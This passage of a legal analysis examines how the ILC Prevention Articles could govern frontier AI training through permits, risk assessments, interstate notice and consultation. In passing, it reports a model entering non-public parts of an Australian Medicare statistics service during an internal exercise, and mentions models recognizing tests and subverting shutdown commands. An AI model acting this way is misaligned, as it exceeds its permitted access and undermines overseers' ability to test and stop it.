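Reinforcement learning on an existing model can also require authorization. Suppose a company trained a model two years ago with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and now wants to use another 3 × 10²⁵ to teach it to find flaws in software. The FRONTIER Act adds later training to the original total, so the model would pass the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Under Article 6, the need for permission depends instead on how the training could change the risk. If the old model was harmless, the company needs permission if the training could make it hazardous, and teaching it to find software flaws might well do that. If the model was already hazardous, the company needs permission if the training might increase the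 risk or alter its nature. A weekly update that makes the model more polite would not need permission in either case.

New tools can make a model more dangerous without further training. A chatbot that could only answer questions poses a different risk once the company lets it run code, spend money or order synthetic DNA. A permit for training alone would not cover this change, because the weights stay the same. Customers also connect tools themselves, and a developer could hardly apply for permission each time. The permit could instead list the kinds of tools that customers may connect, and the developer would apply before allowing another kind.

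### Runs and models that predate the rules

Hazardous activities already under way when a State adopts the Articles also need authorization, and the State must review any permits it has already issued. The State decides whether an activity may continue while its operator applies for authorization.

Letting an existing activity continue while the authority reviews it works well for a power station that will run for decades, but a training run may end in weeks. If a developer is halfway through a three-month run when the law takes effect, and the authority takes a year to decide, letting the run continue is the same as approving it. The authority would need to make a provisional decision quickly, perhaps at the next checkpoint, where the developer can pause without losing its work.

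Finished models need separate treatment because nobody can authorize a training run that is over. But serving a model to customers and using it inside the company are continuing activities, so a government could still require authorization for them. It could start with the most capable hosted and internal models and give their developers a few months to apply. Authorization is much harder to enforce for models with published weights, because thousands of people may be running copies. The government could require permission from large cloud companies that offer such a model and accept that it will not find everyone else who runs one.

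### What the risk assessment should contain

The Commission left the content of the assessment to national law, except that the assessment must describe how the activity might affect other states. It pointed to the Espoo Convention, whose Appendix II lists nine things an environmental impact assessment must contain. The convention does not cover AI training, but its list would be fairly easy to adapt.

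| Espoo item | What a developer could provide |
|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Planned compute, location, kinds of data, training stages, intended users |
| Reasonable alternatives, including no action | A smaller run, less dangerous data, a narrower model, hosted access instead of published weights, not training |
| The environment likely to be affected | Foreign hospitals, power grids, widely used software and populations at risk, with the state of their defences |
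| Potential impact and its significance | The ways in which the model could cause harm abroad, with the likelihood and severity of each |
| Measures to reduce the impact | Removing data, securing the weights, isolating tests, watching for abuse |
| Methods, assumptions and data | Results from smaller runs and earlier models, and how much computing power users might spend |
| Gaps and uncertainties | Abilities that nobody can test yet, and signs that the model recognizes tests |
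| Monitoring and later analysis | Checkpoint tests, incident reports, a comparison of forecasts with results |
| A non-technical summary | An account that ministers and foreign officials can understand |

Of the items in the assessment, a developer would be most tempted to treat alternatives as a formality. Alternatives also matter under Article 10, where states that consult each other consider whether an operator could get comparable results with less risk. A company that mainly sells a programming assistant could train it without detailed virology papers and lose few customers. If it wants to keep the papers, the assessment should explain what they add.

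When describing the no-action alternative, a developer will probably argue that a competitor would train a similar model anyway. That may be true, and the authority should examine the evidence. But if every government accepted this argument, each would permit its own developers' runs because the others would permit theirs. Not training the model would also forgo possible benefits, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The assessment should include these benefits without assuming that only this model could provide them.

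The assessment should give a range of estimates, because a single figure would be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that without AI 10 percent of novices can complete a simulated step in culturing a pathogen, and the developer expects the new model to raise this to 25 percent. If the evidence is also consistent with anything from 15 to 40 percent, the assessment should give that range, and the authority should decide whether it could accept 40 percent. In the *Trail Smelter* case, scientists could study fumes from a working smelter, but before a training run there is no model to study, so an honest assessment will contain large gaps.

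Belfield would have the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. It would include evidence about expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. That covers much of the Espoo list. However, a developer writes a safety case to defend a conclusion, and could argue convincingly that a run is safe enough without discussing a safer alternative or harm in other countries. A regulator should ask about both separately.

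The assessment would contain information that competitors and foreign spies want. An authority that held every developer's training methods would be an obvious target. Officials could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, but would have to keep enough evidence to defend the decision in court. The non-technical summary is less of a problem, because it can describe what a model might do without explaining how to build it.

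### Who answers for the conclusions

The developer would normally prepare the assessment, since it has the data, but the State is responsible for the conclusions. If officials adopt the developer's forecast without checking it, the government cannot later blame the developer for misleading them.

Governments may lack the expertise for this. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new AI rules but finds it more practical to require evaluations of internal models before companies use them to develop successors. But he still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. If the government can't answer, the company in effect makes the decision.

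But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only roughly five frontier laboratories, and it suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. Taxpayers need not fund the assessments, because the Commission expects operators to bear the costs of prevention to the extent that they are responsible for the operation, and a State could charge for applications. A small State that hosts a foreign developer's data centre may still lack the specialists. Article 4 requires States to seek help from international organizations where necessary, and such a State could also ask another government's AI institute to check the assessment, though it would remain responsible for the decision.

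### One application, from plan to release

Imagine a developer that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times its last. At the same chip speed and rental price as in the earlier cost example, 200,000 chips would finish in about 72 days, at a cost of roughly 694 million dollars. Its forecasts put the run in the hazardous category, so it needs a permit. The authority could make its decisions at six points:

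1. Ten months before the run, the developer submits its assessment. The authority repeats some tests on the previous model and decides whether the assessment is reliable enough to use.
2. After waiting up to six months for other states' replies, the authority refuses permission or grants it with conditions. It might cap the run at 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations, forbid internet access during reinforcement learning and set a standard of security for the weights.
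3. After pre-training, the developer tests a checkpoint, and the authority decides whether reinforcement learning may begin.
4. When training ends, the authority decides whether the developer's staff may use the model, and for what.
5. Before release, it decides whether the developer may offer hosted access, publish the weights, or do neither.
6. A year after release, the developer applies for renewal and submits its record of incidents.

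Suppose the permit sets its limit at the top of the forecast range, 40 percent of novices. The model is below the limit after pre-training but reaches 48 percent after reinforcement learning. Stopping the training would no longer help much, so the authority restricts the model to a small testing team while the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. A new trial of the complete service gives 12 percent, close to the figure without AI. The authority then allows hosted access but not publication of the weights, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards.

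For the security condition, a regulator would want an accepted standard. The Commission expects national laws to incorporate existing international standards, but there are few for AI. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level would probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. If a permit required the fifth level, which is meant for attacks by the most capable states, a company might need help from its government's intelligence agencies to meet it.

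Mark and Scher propose permits for training, for releasing weights and for offering access to customers. They take the separate stages partly from American nuclear regulation, in which a company needs permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. Their list has no separate permit for internal deployment, which the fourth decision above covers. Without one, a developer could use a dangerous model for its own research for months before anyone outside had to approve it.

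Separate stages also put the developer's money at risk. The Shoreham nuclear plant near New York cost about 6 billion dollars and closed in 1989 without operating commercially, after local authorities refused to take part in its evacuation plan. A developer could likewise spend 694 million dollars on a model and then fail to get permission to release it. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The training permit should therefore state that it gives no right to release the model and specify which test results would prevent release. Otherwise officials may feel obliged to approve a model because it was expensive.

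### Delay and the advantage of large companies

If training methods become six times more efficient each year, they become about 4.5 times more efficient in ten months. The developer could then reach the same capability with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, so its original plan would be out of date before the run began. This is why Mark and Scher think administrative procedure may prove too slow for AI.

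The permit could reduce the problem by letting the developer change methods as long as its updated forecast stays within the approved range. A developer could also apply for its next run while training the current one. It must avoid reserving the chips too early, since 200,000 idle chips would cost $9.6 million a day. A government that wants a quick decision still has to give the affected states a fair chance to reply.

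Belfield expected his proposals to add little burden because only a few companies can afford frontier runs, which they already plan for months and carry out once or twice a year. He acknowledged that the proposals would be much less persuasive if algorithms improved significantly. This is now a serious difficulty because companies can train some leading models with less compute than his threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

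It also worsens the effect on competition. An application that costs 5 million dollars adds less than 1 percent to the cost of a 694 million dollar run, but 25 percent to the cost of a 20 million dollar run. A small company with an efficient method would pay proportionately far more than an established one for a model of similar risk. Belfield would also let governments deny large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that do not comply. That would be effective, but it could also allow a regulator to keep new competitors out.

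Charging fees in proportion to spending would help smaller companies, as would having the authority run the expensive tests itself. The authority should not limit the number of permits, or make them easier to get for an established company than for a newcomer whose model poses the same risk. A company with a large legal department would still have an advantage. That is a reason to keep the procedure simple and apply it to few runs, more than a reason not to require permits for the runs that could do disastrous harm.

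### Suspending or withdrawing a permit

Article 6 lets the State match its response to the seriousness of a breach. A late test report would justify a warning or a fine, while training on undeclared pathogen data would justify stopping the run. Stopping is technically simple because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it if the authority is satisfied.

Article 6 does not cover the case where a developer complies with its permit but new evidence shows that the run is more dangerous than anyone thought. The State cannot ignore that evidence, because its duty of due diligence continues after authorization. In 1997, the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to look afresh at the environmental effects of a power plant on the Danube, built under a 1977 treaty. A training permit should allow the authority to reopen its decision when such evidence emerges. Otherwise,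 the developer could object that it had done everything required of it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to enforce the withdrawal of authorization through the chips. They would carry out a very large training run only with a cryptographic licence, which a developer could get after passing an audit. The licence would expire after a set time, so the authority could end the run by not renewing it. Unlike under tacit approval, a run would stop if an overworked authority did nothing. The scheme would require hardware that existing data centres lack, and whoever issued the licences would have great power over the industry. Several governments could issue them jointly to reduce that danger.

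Once training has finished, withdrawing the training permit does almost nothing unless the permit also covers what happens to the weights. The authority can order a developer to stop serving a hosted model, which makes it unavailable within minutes. It can also order the developer to stop using the model internally, lock the weights away or delete them. Deletion is hard to verify because an inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one server but not that nobody kept a copy elsewhere. The permit should therefore require the developer to record every copy from the first checkpoint on.

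Sanders and Casar would have their agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands. That could make a hosted model safer, but it would not affect copies that thieves or customers already had. If the weights are abroad, the State can only inform other governments and ask for their help. Under Article 12, the States concerned continue to exchange information for as long as they think appropriate, even after the activity has ended.

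### Controlling release instead of training

Several American proposals regulate the release of a model but not its training. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models.

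Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge prohibit a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of prior authorization under Article 6, which requires the government's permission before a hazardous activity begins. Under the draft, a model could go ahead unless somebody proved such a threat. The Articles also cover activities with a low probability of disaster, which would rarely count as an imminent threat.

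There are good reasons to prefer control at release. It lets the authority test the finished model instead of relying on forecasts, and it does not hold up research that may lead nowhere. Most harm from misuse also requires outsiders to have access to the model. If a government could establish that a particular run posed no significant risk until the model was released, release would be the hazardous activity, and a release permit would satisfy Article 6.

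For the most capable models that is difficult to establish, because much can go wrong before release. Baker similarly argues that rules controlling only particular uses of AI would not prevent a malfunction or loss of control in a use the rules allow. Release control has the same weakness, because it applies only after the developer has run the model.

Monitoring after release is also necessary under either approach. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, considers testing before deployment important but insufficient and wants developers to report harmful incidents as well. An authority could tighten or withdraw a permit in response to such reports. State laws in California, New York and Illinois already include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

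A government that accepted the case for release control could still meet Article 6 by making the training permit comparatively easy to get. The permit would focus on risks before release, such as theft of the weights, tests with internet access and unsupervised internal use. The government would save the most demanding tests for the finished model, provided it had not already promised to allow the release.

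## Notifying and consulting states when the risk is global

Before a government permits a hazardous training run, Articles 8 to 12 require it to inform the countries at risk and, if any of them asks, to discuss the plan with them. The International Law Commission took much of this procedure from rules on shared rivers. A dam or a paper mill on a river usually affects one or two countries downstream, whereas a frontier model could endanger every country at once.

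### Notice, waiting and consultation

Article 8 requires the State of origin to send the risk assessment and the technical information behind it with its notice. The Commission expected the notice to include the analysis that led the government to find a risk, not just raw data. For a training run, that would mean the results from smaller models and the officials' reasons for classing the run as hazardous. The duty covers only "available" information, so the State of origin need not do new research for the recipients. It must still pass on relevant data that emerges later, such as a checkpoint's unexpectedly high score on a hacking test.

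If the State of origin grants permission after the wait of up to six months and then learns that the activity also endangers a country it had not considered, it must notify that country within a reasonable time. With AI, such a danger could come to light if researchers found that a model already in use could break into software that another country's hospitals depend on. The International Court of Justice based a similar duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" in the *Corfu Channel* case, but whether customary law requires notification of a planned activity is a separate question.

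Consultations begin when any State concerned requests them, and the participants first agree on a time frame. Each side must be open to changing its position, since negotiations are not meaningful otherwise, as the Court held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. A government that sent officials only to announce a decision it had already made would therefore breach Article 9. The Commission gave no veto to the State likely to be affected, partly because such a State might act in bad faith to paralyse genuine negotiations, as the *Lake Lanoux* tribunal had remarked.

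The two sides look for an "equitable balance of interests" using the factors in Article 10, a list that is open-ended and unranked. One factor is the standard that the State likely to be affected applies to similar activities at home. China would have a weak case for asking the United States to forbid internet access during reinforcement learning if China let its own developers allow it. Another factor is each side's willingness to contribute to the cost of prevention. A country that wants more protection than the State of origin has to provide can offer to help pay for it, for example by funding extra tests of whether a model can attack the control systems in that country's power stations.

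### When a state receives no notice

A country that learns of a dangerous project from another source can use Article 11 to ask the State of origin for what the Commission called a "second look". The requesting country must document its concern, and a vague fear does not qualify. If the State of origin still finds no duty to notify, it must document its reasons. The requesting country can then insist on prompt consultations, during which it may ask for the project to be suspended.

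Developers keep most of the evidence about an unfinished model secret, so a foreign government would struggle to document its concern. A general warning that AI might escape human control would probably not be enough. The government could make a better case from the developer's published tests of its previous model, or from an incident on its own territory. Australia may already have had such an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The harm was probably too small to count as significant, but Australia could cite the incident when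 asking what precautions the company would take in its next run.

In the earlier example, suspending the training run for 30 days would cost 288 million dollars if the chips sat idle. The developer could use the chips for other work, or the State of origin could propose a cheaper measure, such as disconnecting the model from the internet until the consultations end.

Once the activity is under way, Article 12 requires the State likely to be affected to share what it knows too. If its security agency noticed criminals using a foreign model to attack hospitals, that State would have to tell the State of origin. The Commission extended the exchange of information beyond the end of an activity because it was thinking of nuclear waste, which needs monitoring long after a reactor has closed. Stored model weights are similar, since thieves could still take them years after the developer stopped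 using them.

### Secrets

Article 14 lets the State of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The Commission called this a narrow exception, but it could cover most of the useful information about a training run, because training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets and a government might regard a model's hacking ability as a military capability.

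The State of origin must still provide as much information as it can, which the Commission took to include a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. So a State relying on the exception can send a shorter notice, but it still seems to have to send one. For example, if it warned that a model may be able to break into a common type of hospital software, the recipient could start repairs, and the State would not need to explain how the attack works. A warning only that the model "may pose cyber risks" would be nearly useless.

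A leak becomes more likely as more governments receive a notice. If each of 192 governments had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85 percent. A sensible compromise would be to send every government the general description and give the details only to those that need them to protect particular systems.

### A procedure designed for a few states

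The Commission wrote in explaining Article 12 that the activities it had in mind were "most likely to involve a few States", which could exchange information directly. It also expected the State likely to be affected to know which areas near the border were especially vulnerable. But the definition of the State likely to be affected covers "the State or States" at risk and sets no upper limit. The Articles can therefore apply to a global risk, though notification and consultation would then involve States around the world.

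If a training run in one of the United Nations' 193 member states could seriously harm people in all the others, the State of origin must notify 192 states and may have to consult each of them. Leading developers release new models every few months. If five developers in the same country each started four hazardous runs a year, their government would send 3,840 notices annually. If every notice led to just one day of consultations, the government would need about 17 full-time teams of negotiators. A small foreign ministry receiving these notices would have to read 20 technical assessments a year about models it could not test.

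The waiting periods for the 192 notices run at the same time. A single neighbour can end the wait by replying within a week or two, but with 192 recipients the wait depends on the slowest reply. Even if each government had a 99 percent chance of answering within two months, the chance that all of them would is only about 15 percent. The State of origin would usually have to wait the full six months. GCSP describes a voluntary American framework that gives the US government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. A government content with 30 days for its own officials is unlikely to offer foreign ones six months, though the six months would come before training and could overlap with other preparations.

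The dispute rules are also designed for few participants. If the parties cannot agree on how to settle a dispute, any of them can request a fact-finding commission, made up of one member nominated by each side and a neutral chairperson. If several states on one side cannot agree on a common member, each may nominate its own, and the other side may nominate the same number. A dispute between one State of origin and all other UN members could therefore produce a commission of 385 people, with 192 nominated by each side and a chairperson.

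It may also be unclear which states are at risk. A pathogen that spreads easily endangers nearly every country, but a hacking agent might threaten only those that use a particular kind of equipment. Suppose a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people in a single country, and each of 192 foreign countries is equally likely to be the target. The run clearly creates a risk of disastrous harm abroad, but the chance for any particular country is only 1 in 192,000. The State of origin could hardly rely on that low figure to avoid notifying anyone, because the Articles would then apply to the run without giving any state a right to hear about it.

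### Why states may not object

Separate consultations can make a large global risk look small. Under Article 10, states weigh an activity's advantages for the State of origin against the potential harm to the State likely to be affected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training run would earn its State of origin 10 billion dollars and create an expected loss of 100 million dollars in each of 192 other countries. In talks with any one of them, the benefit would look a hundred times larger than the harm, but the losses total 19.2 billion dollars, nearly twice the benefit. Because the Articles define the State likely to be affected as one or more states, the State of origin should count all the losses together. It could also argue that other countries would share in benefits such as new medicines, since Article 10's list of factors is open-ended.

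Now suppose that safeguards would halve the losses, and that any one country could obtain them by requesting consultations. If the request annoyed the State of origin enough to cost that country 60 million dollars in trade, it would lose more than the 50 million dollars it saved. It would do better to stay silent, even though its request would have saved the other 191 countries 9.55 billion dollars in total. Each country might also hope that another would make the request.

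Many governments would probably behave this way. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, notes that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have everything needed to build frontier models. For most other countries, the pressing problem is getting access to the technology. A government that wants chips or cheap access to a model has good reason not to ask its supplier to suspend training.

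The United States and China are better placed to object to each other's training runs, but each would then invite the same questions about its own developers. That may deter both from objecting. It could also help them reach an agreement, because each can offer the other the same kind of information it wants in return.

The law on climate change developed partly because some countries had much more to lose than others. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion. No country is in an obviously similar position on the risk of a global AI disaster, which threatens all countries in roughly the same way. A country that had already suffered a serious attack by an AI agent might be the most likely to lead a similar campaign.

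### One notice for every state

The Commission suggested that states can exchange information through international organizations, instead of directly, when the information might concern many states. It wrote this about activities already under way, but it also left states free to choose how to send the first notice. A State of origin could therefore probably file a single notice with an organization that passed it on to every member.

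A nuclear safety treaty adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a precedent. It requires a state to report certain accidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the states that may be physically affected, which it can notify through the Agency. The treaty covers accidents that have already happened, so it has no waiting period before a reactor starts up. No international organization has a comparable role for AI.

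Joint consultations would help too, and Article 9 doesn't forbid them. If countries negotiated through the UN's five regional groups, each run would require five sets of talks instead of 192, and the 20 runs in the earlier example would require 100 a year. Countries in a group could share the cost of experts. They could also agree on a shorter wait, because six months is the maximum. But a group could easily ignore the one member whose power grid was unusually vulnerable.

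States could also restrict the procedure to fewer runs. Stauffacher recommends a narrow binding agreement on loss of control and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Under this proposal, governments would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as common formats for incident reports, and keep full discretion over everything else. Restricting the procedure would reduce the number of notices, but a run below the agreed threshold could still create a risk that the Prevention Articles cover.

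### Rules for the global environment

Environmental lawyers have already had to adapt duties between neighbours to harm that affects the whole world. The International Law Commission's 2021 *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of the Atmosphere* cover both pollution that drifts between countries and damage to the atmosphere as a whole. States have to assess activities likely to have a significant adverse impact and cooperate with each other and with relevant international organizations. The guidelines contain no detailed system of notices, replies and waiting periods, which makes them easier to apply to a global problem but leaves a worried country with fewer specific procedures to insist on.

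The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) is more specific. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers, and its resolutions do not bind states. This one covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and closely follows the Prevention Articles in defining risk. Under it, a state that finds a risk of harm to these areas must take timely measures to notify *all* other states, including through international organizations. The state must also start consultations once it becomes aware of the risk, without waiting for a request. Any state may hold it responsible for a breach.

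The resolution has no six-month standstill and no equivalent of Article 14, though it requires a state to publish its information only "to the extent possible". It would be a good model for AI because a state could issue one public notice and begin one discussion without first working out which countries were at risk. But without a standstill, a government could start consultations and authorize a training run the next day. An AI treaty could combine a single public notice with a fixed waiting period of perhaps two months.

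In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm applies to climate change and is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm". Several states had argued that the duty does not apply because the harm is global and builds up from many sources. The Court also held that states owe their duties to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole. A state that has suffered no injury can therefore complain of a breach and demand that it stop, without proving that any damage has occurred.

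Jutta Brunnée, a law professor, concludes on Völkerrechtsblog that the procedural duties, such as assessing a risk and cooperating in good faith, must also be owed to everyone. The inference is reasonable, but the Institute's resolution is not independent support for it, because Brunnée was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

### Whether these rules carry over to AI

The Court was discussing the climate system and other parts of the environment, so its reasoning covers a data centre's emissions but not a model's dangerous abilities. The Institute's resolution is also expressly limited to the environment.

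The Court's answer to the argument about global harm seems to apply beyond climate change. If harming the whole world excused a state from a duty to prevent harm, the most dangerous activities would be the least regulated. There seems to be no good reason to reject that excuse for carbon dioxide but accept it for an epidemic. Supporters of a wider rule can also point out that the Court derived its conclusions from a general duty of due diligence, and that human survival concerns all states at least as much as the climate does.

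Environmental law needs special rules for the high seas and the atmosphere partly because no state owns them. If a ship dumps waste in the middle of the ocean, there may be no injured state to complain. An AI disaster would mostly harm people and property inside states, and each of those states could already rely on the Prevention Articles. The Articles cover harm in other states, however many there are, so they can apply to a global AI risk without support from the climate opinion.

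The opinion would give unaffected states a right to complain, which would be most useful when the risk is not global. Suppose a hacking agent threatened the power grid of a small country that depended on the State of origin for trade and weapons. The small country might be afraid to object, and a larger one could object in its place. Under the Prevention Articles alone, the larger country would have that right only if it was also at risk, because the Commission only encouraged unaffected states to help.

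Allowing every state to complain would not give any of them a reason to do so, and each would have one more reason to wait for another state to act. The evidence on AI risk is also less settled than the evidence on climate change, where the Court could rely on scientific findings that nobody seriously disputed. A state complaining about a particular training run would first have to show that it created a significant risk.

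The method of sending one notice to every state can therefore be applied to AI without much difficulty, because it is not specific to the environment. The right of any state to enforce the duty so far rests only on analogy, so a new agreement or a future court would have to settle it.

### Diplomatic channels in late 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to create a channel for the world's two leading AI powers to communicate about AI incidents, and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The arrangement therefore seems to depend more on political will than on any legal duty.

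US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the channel to let either government swiftly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Article 17 of the Prevention Articles similarly requires the State of origin to notify the State likely to be affected of an emergency without delay. But EconoTimes reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. The next meeting of the dialogue was due that month, but the governments had announced no separate date. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the article, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

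A common definition would help with this problem. GCSP suggests one that includes the theft of model weights, the failure of biological safeguards, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. It also suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, which is reasonable for a theft that investigators need time to confirm but much too slow for an AI agent attacking a foreign power grid, where an early, incomplete warning could prevent retaliation against the wrong government.

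The dialogue could serve as a forum for Article 9 consultations. Bessent put pre-release checks of advanced systems on the American agenda, though China's public summary did not list that subject. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, much as Article 14 would allow. Even if this worked, it would cover only two countries. Australia, for example, could not use the channel to ask about the model that got into its Medicare service.

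Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include more countries. The Prime Minister's Office wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. The table compares how the American-Chinese arrangement and the Compact could do what the Articles are meant to do.

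| Function | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Manchester Compact, if states agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a hazardous run (Article 8) | Neither government has announced this | Possible, if openness about risks begins before training |
| Consultation (Article 9) | Possible between the two countries | Common standards, but no announced procedure for particular runs |
| Second look (Article 11) | Either country could raise a run in the dialogue | Independent checks could supply the evidence |
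| Continuing exchange (Article 12) | Possible, starting with less sensitive information | Yes, if developers share what they know |
| Emergency warning (Article 17) | Yes, this is the channel's main purpose | Yes, if governments pass on developers' reports quickly |

The Compact's most practical contribution might be expertise. Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. The Institute could explain a technical notice to a government that has no specialists, or help it document a request for a reassessment. It also plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If states accepted them, the standards would give Article 9 consultations a common starting point.

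Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain could therefore promise to share information about risks before it has a dedicated law compelling developers to provide that information.

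The G20 would also leave out many of the countries that a global risk threatens. About half of the UN's members do not belong to it, even through the European Union or the African Union. According to a 2024 UN report that Stauffacher cites, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Stauffacher proposes negotiating binding rules in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all members, and pairing them with help for poorer countries to get access to AI. The Dialogue could also circulate notices of hazardous training runs to every government, if states gave it that task and the staff to do it.

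## Whether the Prevention Articles bind states

The Prevention Articles do not themselves bind states. They are a draft that no state has signed or ratified. A duty in them, such as sending notices or requiring permits, is binding only if it also exists in customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. A court would have to examine each duty separately. Some probably bind every state, and others almost certainly bind none.

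### From a proposed treaty to a recurring agenda item

When the International Law Commission finishes a draft, its statute lets it recommend that the UN General Assembly take no action, take note of or adopt the report, recommend the draft to states as the basis for a treaty, or call a conference to conclude one (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*). The Commission recommended a convention based on the Prevention Articles, as the General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) recalls. According to Pemmaraju, the Commission's drafters had in mind a framework convention, a treaty of general duties that states later fill in with more detailed agreements.

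The Assembly has neither followed this recommendation nor rejected it. It first passed a resolution on the subject in December 2001. In 2007 it attached the text of the Articles to another resolution and commended them to governments, "without prejudice to any future action". It returned to the subject in 2010, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commends the Articles "once again", invites comments on a possible convention, and puts the item on the agenda for the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee) adopted the draft without a vote. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the Articles, and in 2022 states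 were still debating whether to draft one.

None of these resolutions makes the Articles binding, because the Assembly has no general power to legislate for states. A resolution can still be evidence of customary law if it shows that states regard a rule as law. Commending a text to governments without deciding what to do with it next is weak evidence of that.

### What states said in 2022

Seventeen delegations, some speaking for groups of countries, discussed the Articles in the Sixth Committee in October 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023) shows that they disagreed about whether the Articles should become a treaty. The United States strongly favoured keeping the Articles in their current form and thought it most appropriate to treat them as non-binding standards. Türkiye also wanted them to stay non-binding, so that law and practice could develop.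 New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, argued that courts and governments already relied on the text and that a convention would add little.

Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico, Portugal and Sierra Leone favoured a treaty. Sierra Leone complained that states kept postponing action to let the Commission's drafts mature, and that they could repeat this argument forever. It mentioned the committee's reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's work. El Salvador suggested a model law as a fallback.

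A treaty with few members can make its rules look less accepted than they did as a draft. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, also based on a Commission draft, took 17 years to get enough ratifications to enter into force. This was a good practical argument against a treaty, but nobody made it in the debate.

A state's view on whether the Articles should become a treaty does not show whether it thinks the duties already bind it. Egypt wanted a treaty but also called the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm an established customary rule. Algeria thought the Articles could impose no obligations until they became the basis of a binding agreement. Chile saw the Articles as a mixture of existing custom and new proposals, and the small island states said that parts of the text reflected custom. Iran described the Articles as mostly proposals for new law, but said that principles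 such as prevention, prior authorization and notification were undisputed and that the controversy would be over how to apply them.

Some delegations also wanted to change the scope of the Articles. Cameroon found Article 1 too broad and ambiguous, and preferred concrete criteria such as the type of activity. Egypt asked for a clearer definition of "physical consequences", the phrase on which most of the argument about AI depends. No delegation mentioned AI, and neither China nor Britain spoke. If states negotiate a convention, they could settle whether it covers frontier training, but they could just as easily do so by narrowing Article 1 to clearly exclude it.

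### How a draft article can state binding law

The Commission's statute gives it two tasks: codification, which means writing down rules that states already follow as law, and progressive development, which means drafting rules where the law is missing or unsettled. The Commission did not sort the Prevention Articles into these two groups, so a reader cannot tell from the text which of them were already law in 2001.

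Where an article codifies custom, the custom binds states and the article only restates it. A new proposal can also become custom later if states begin to follow it because they believe the law requires it. The requirement to assess impacts seems to have developed this way. Pemmaraju quotes an earlier commentator who saw it as "a progressive trend in international law", and by 2010 the International Court of Justice was treating it as an existing duty. A proposal that never becomes custom binds only the states that put it in a treaty.

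The Commission's approval does not by itself make a proposal law. In April 2026 it voted 23 to 4, with three abstentions, for an article limiting the immunity of foreign officials. Fedorov and colleagues report that, by the Russian member's count, only three members had said the year before that the article reflected customary law, and at least ten had said it did not. Members also disagreed about whether the commentary should label articles as codification or development at all.

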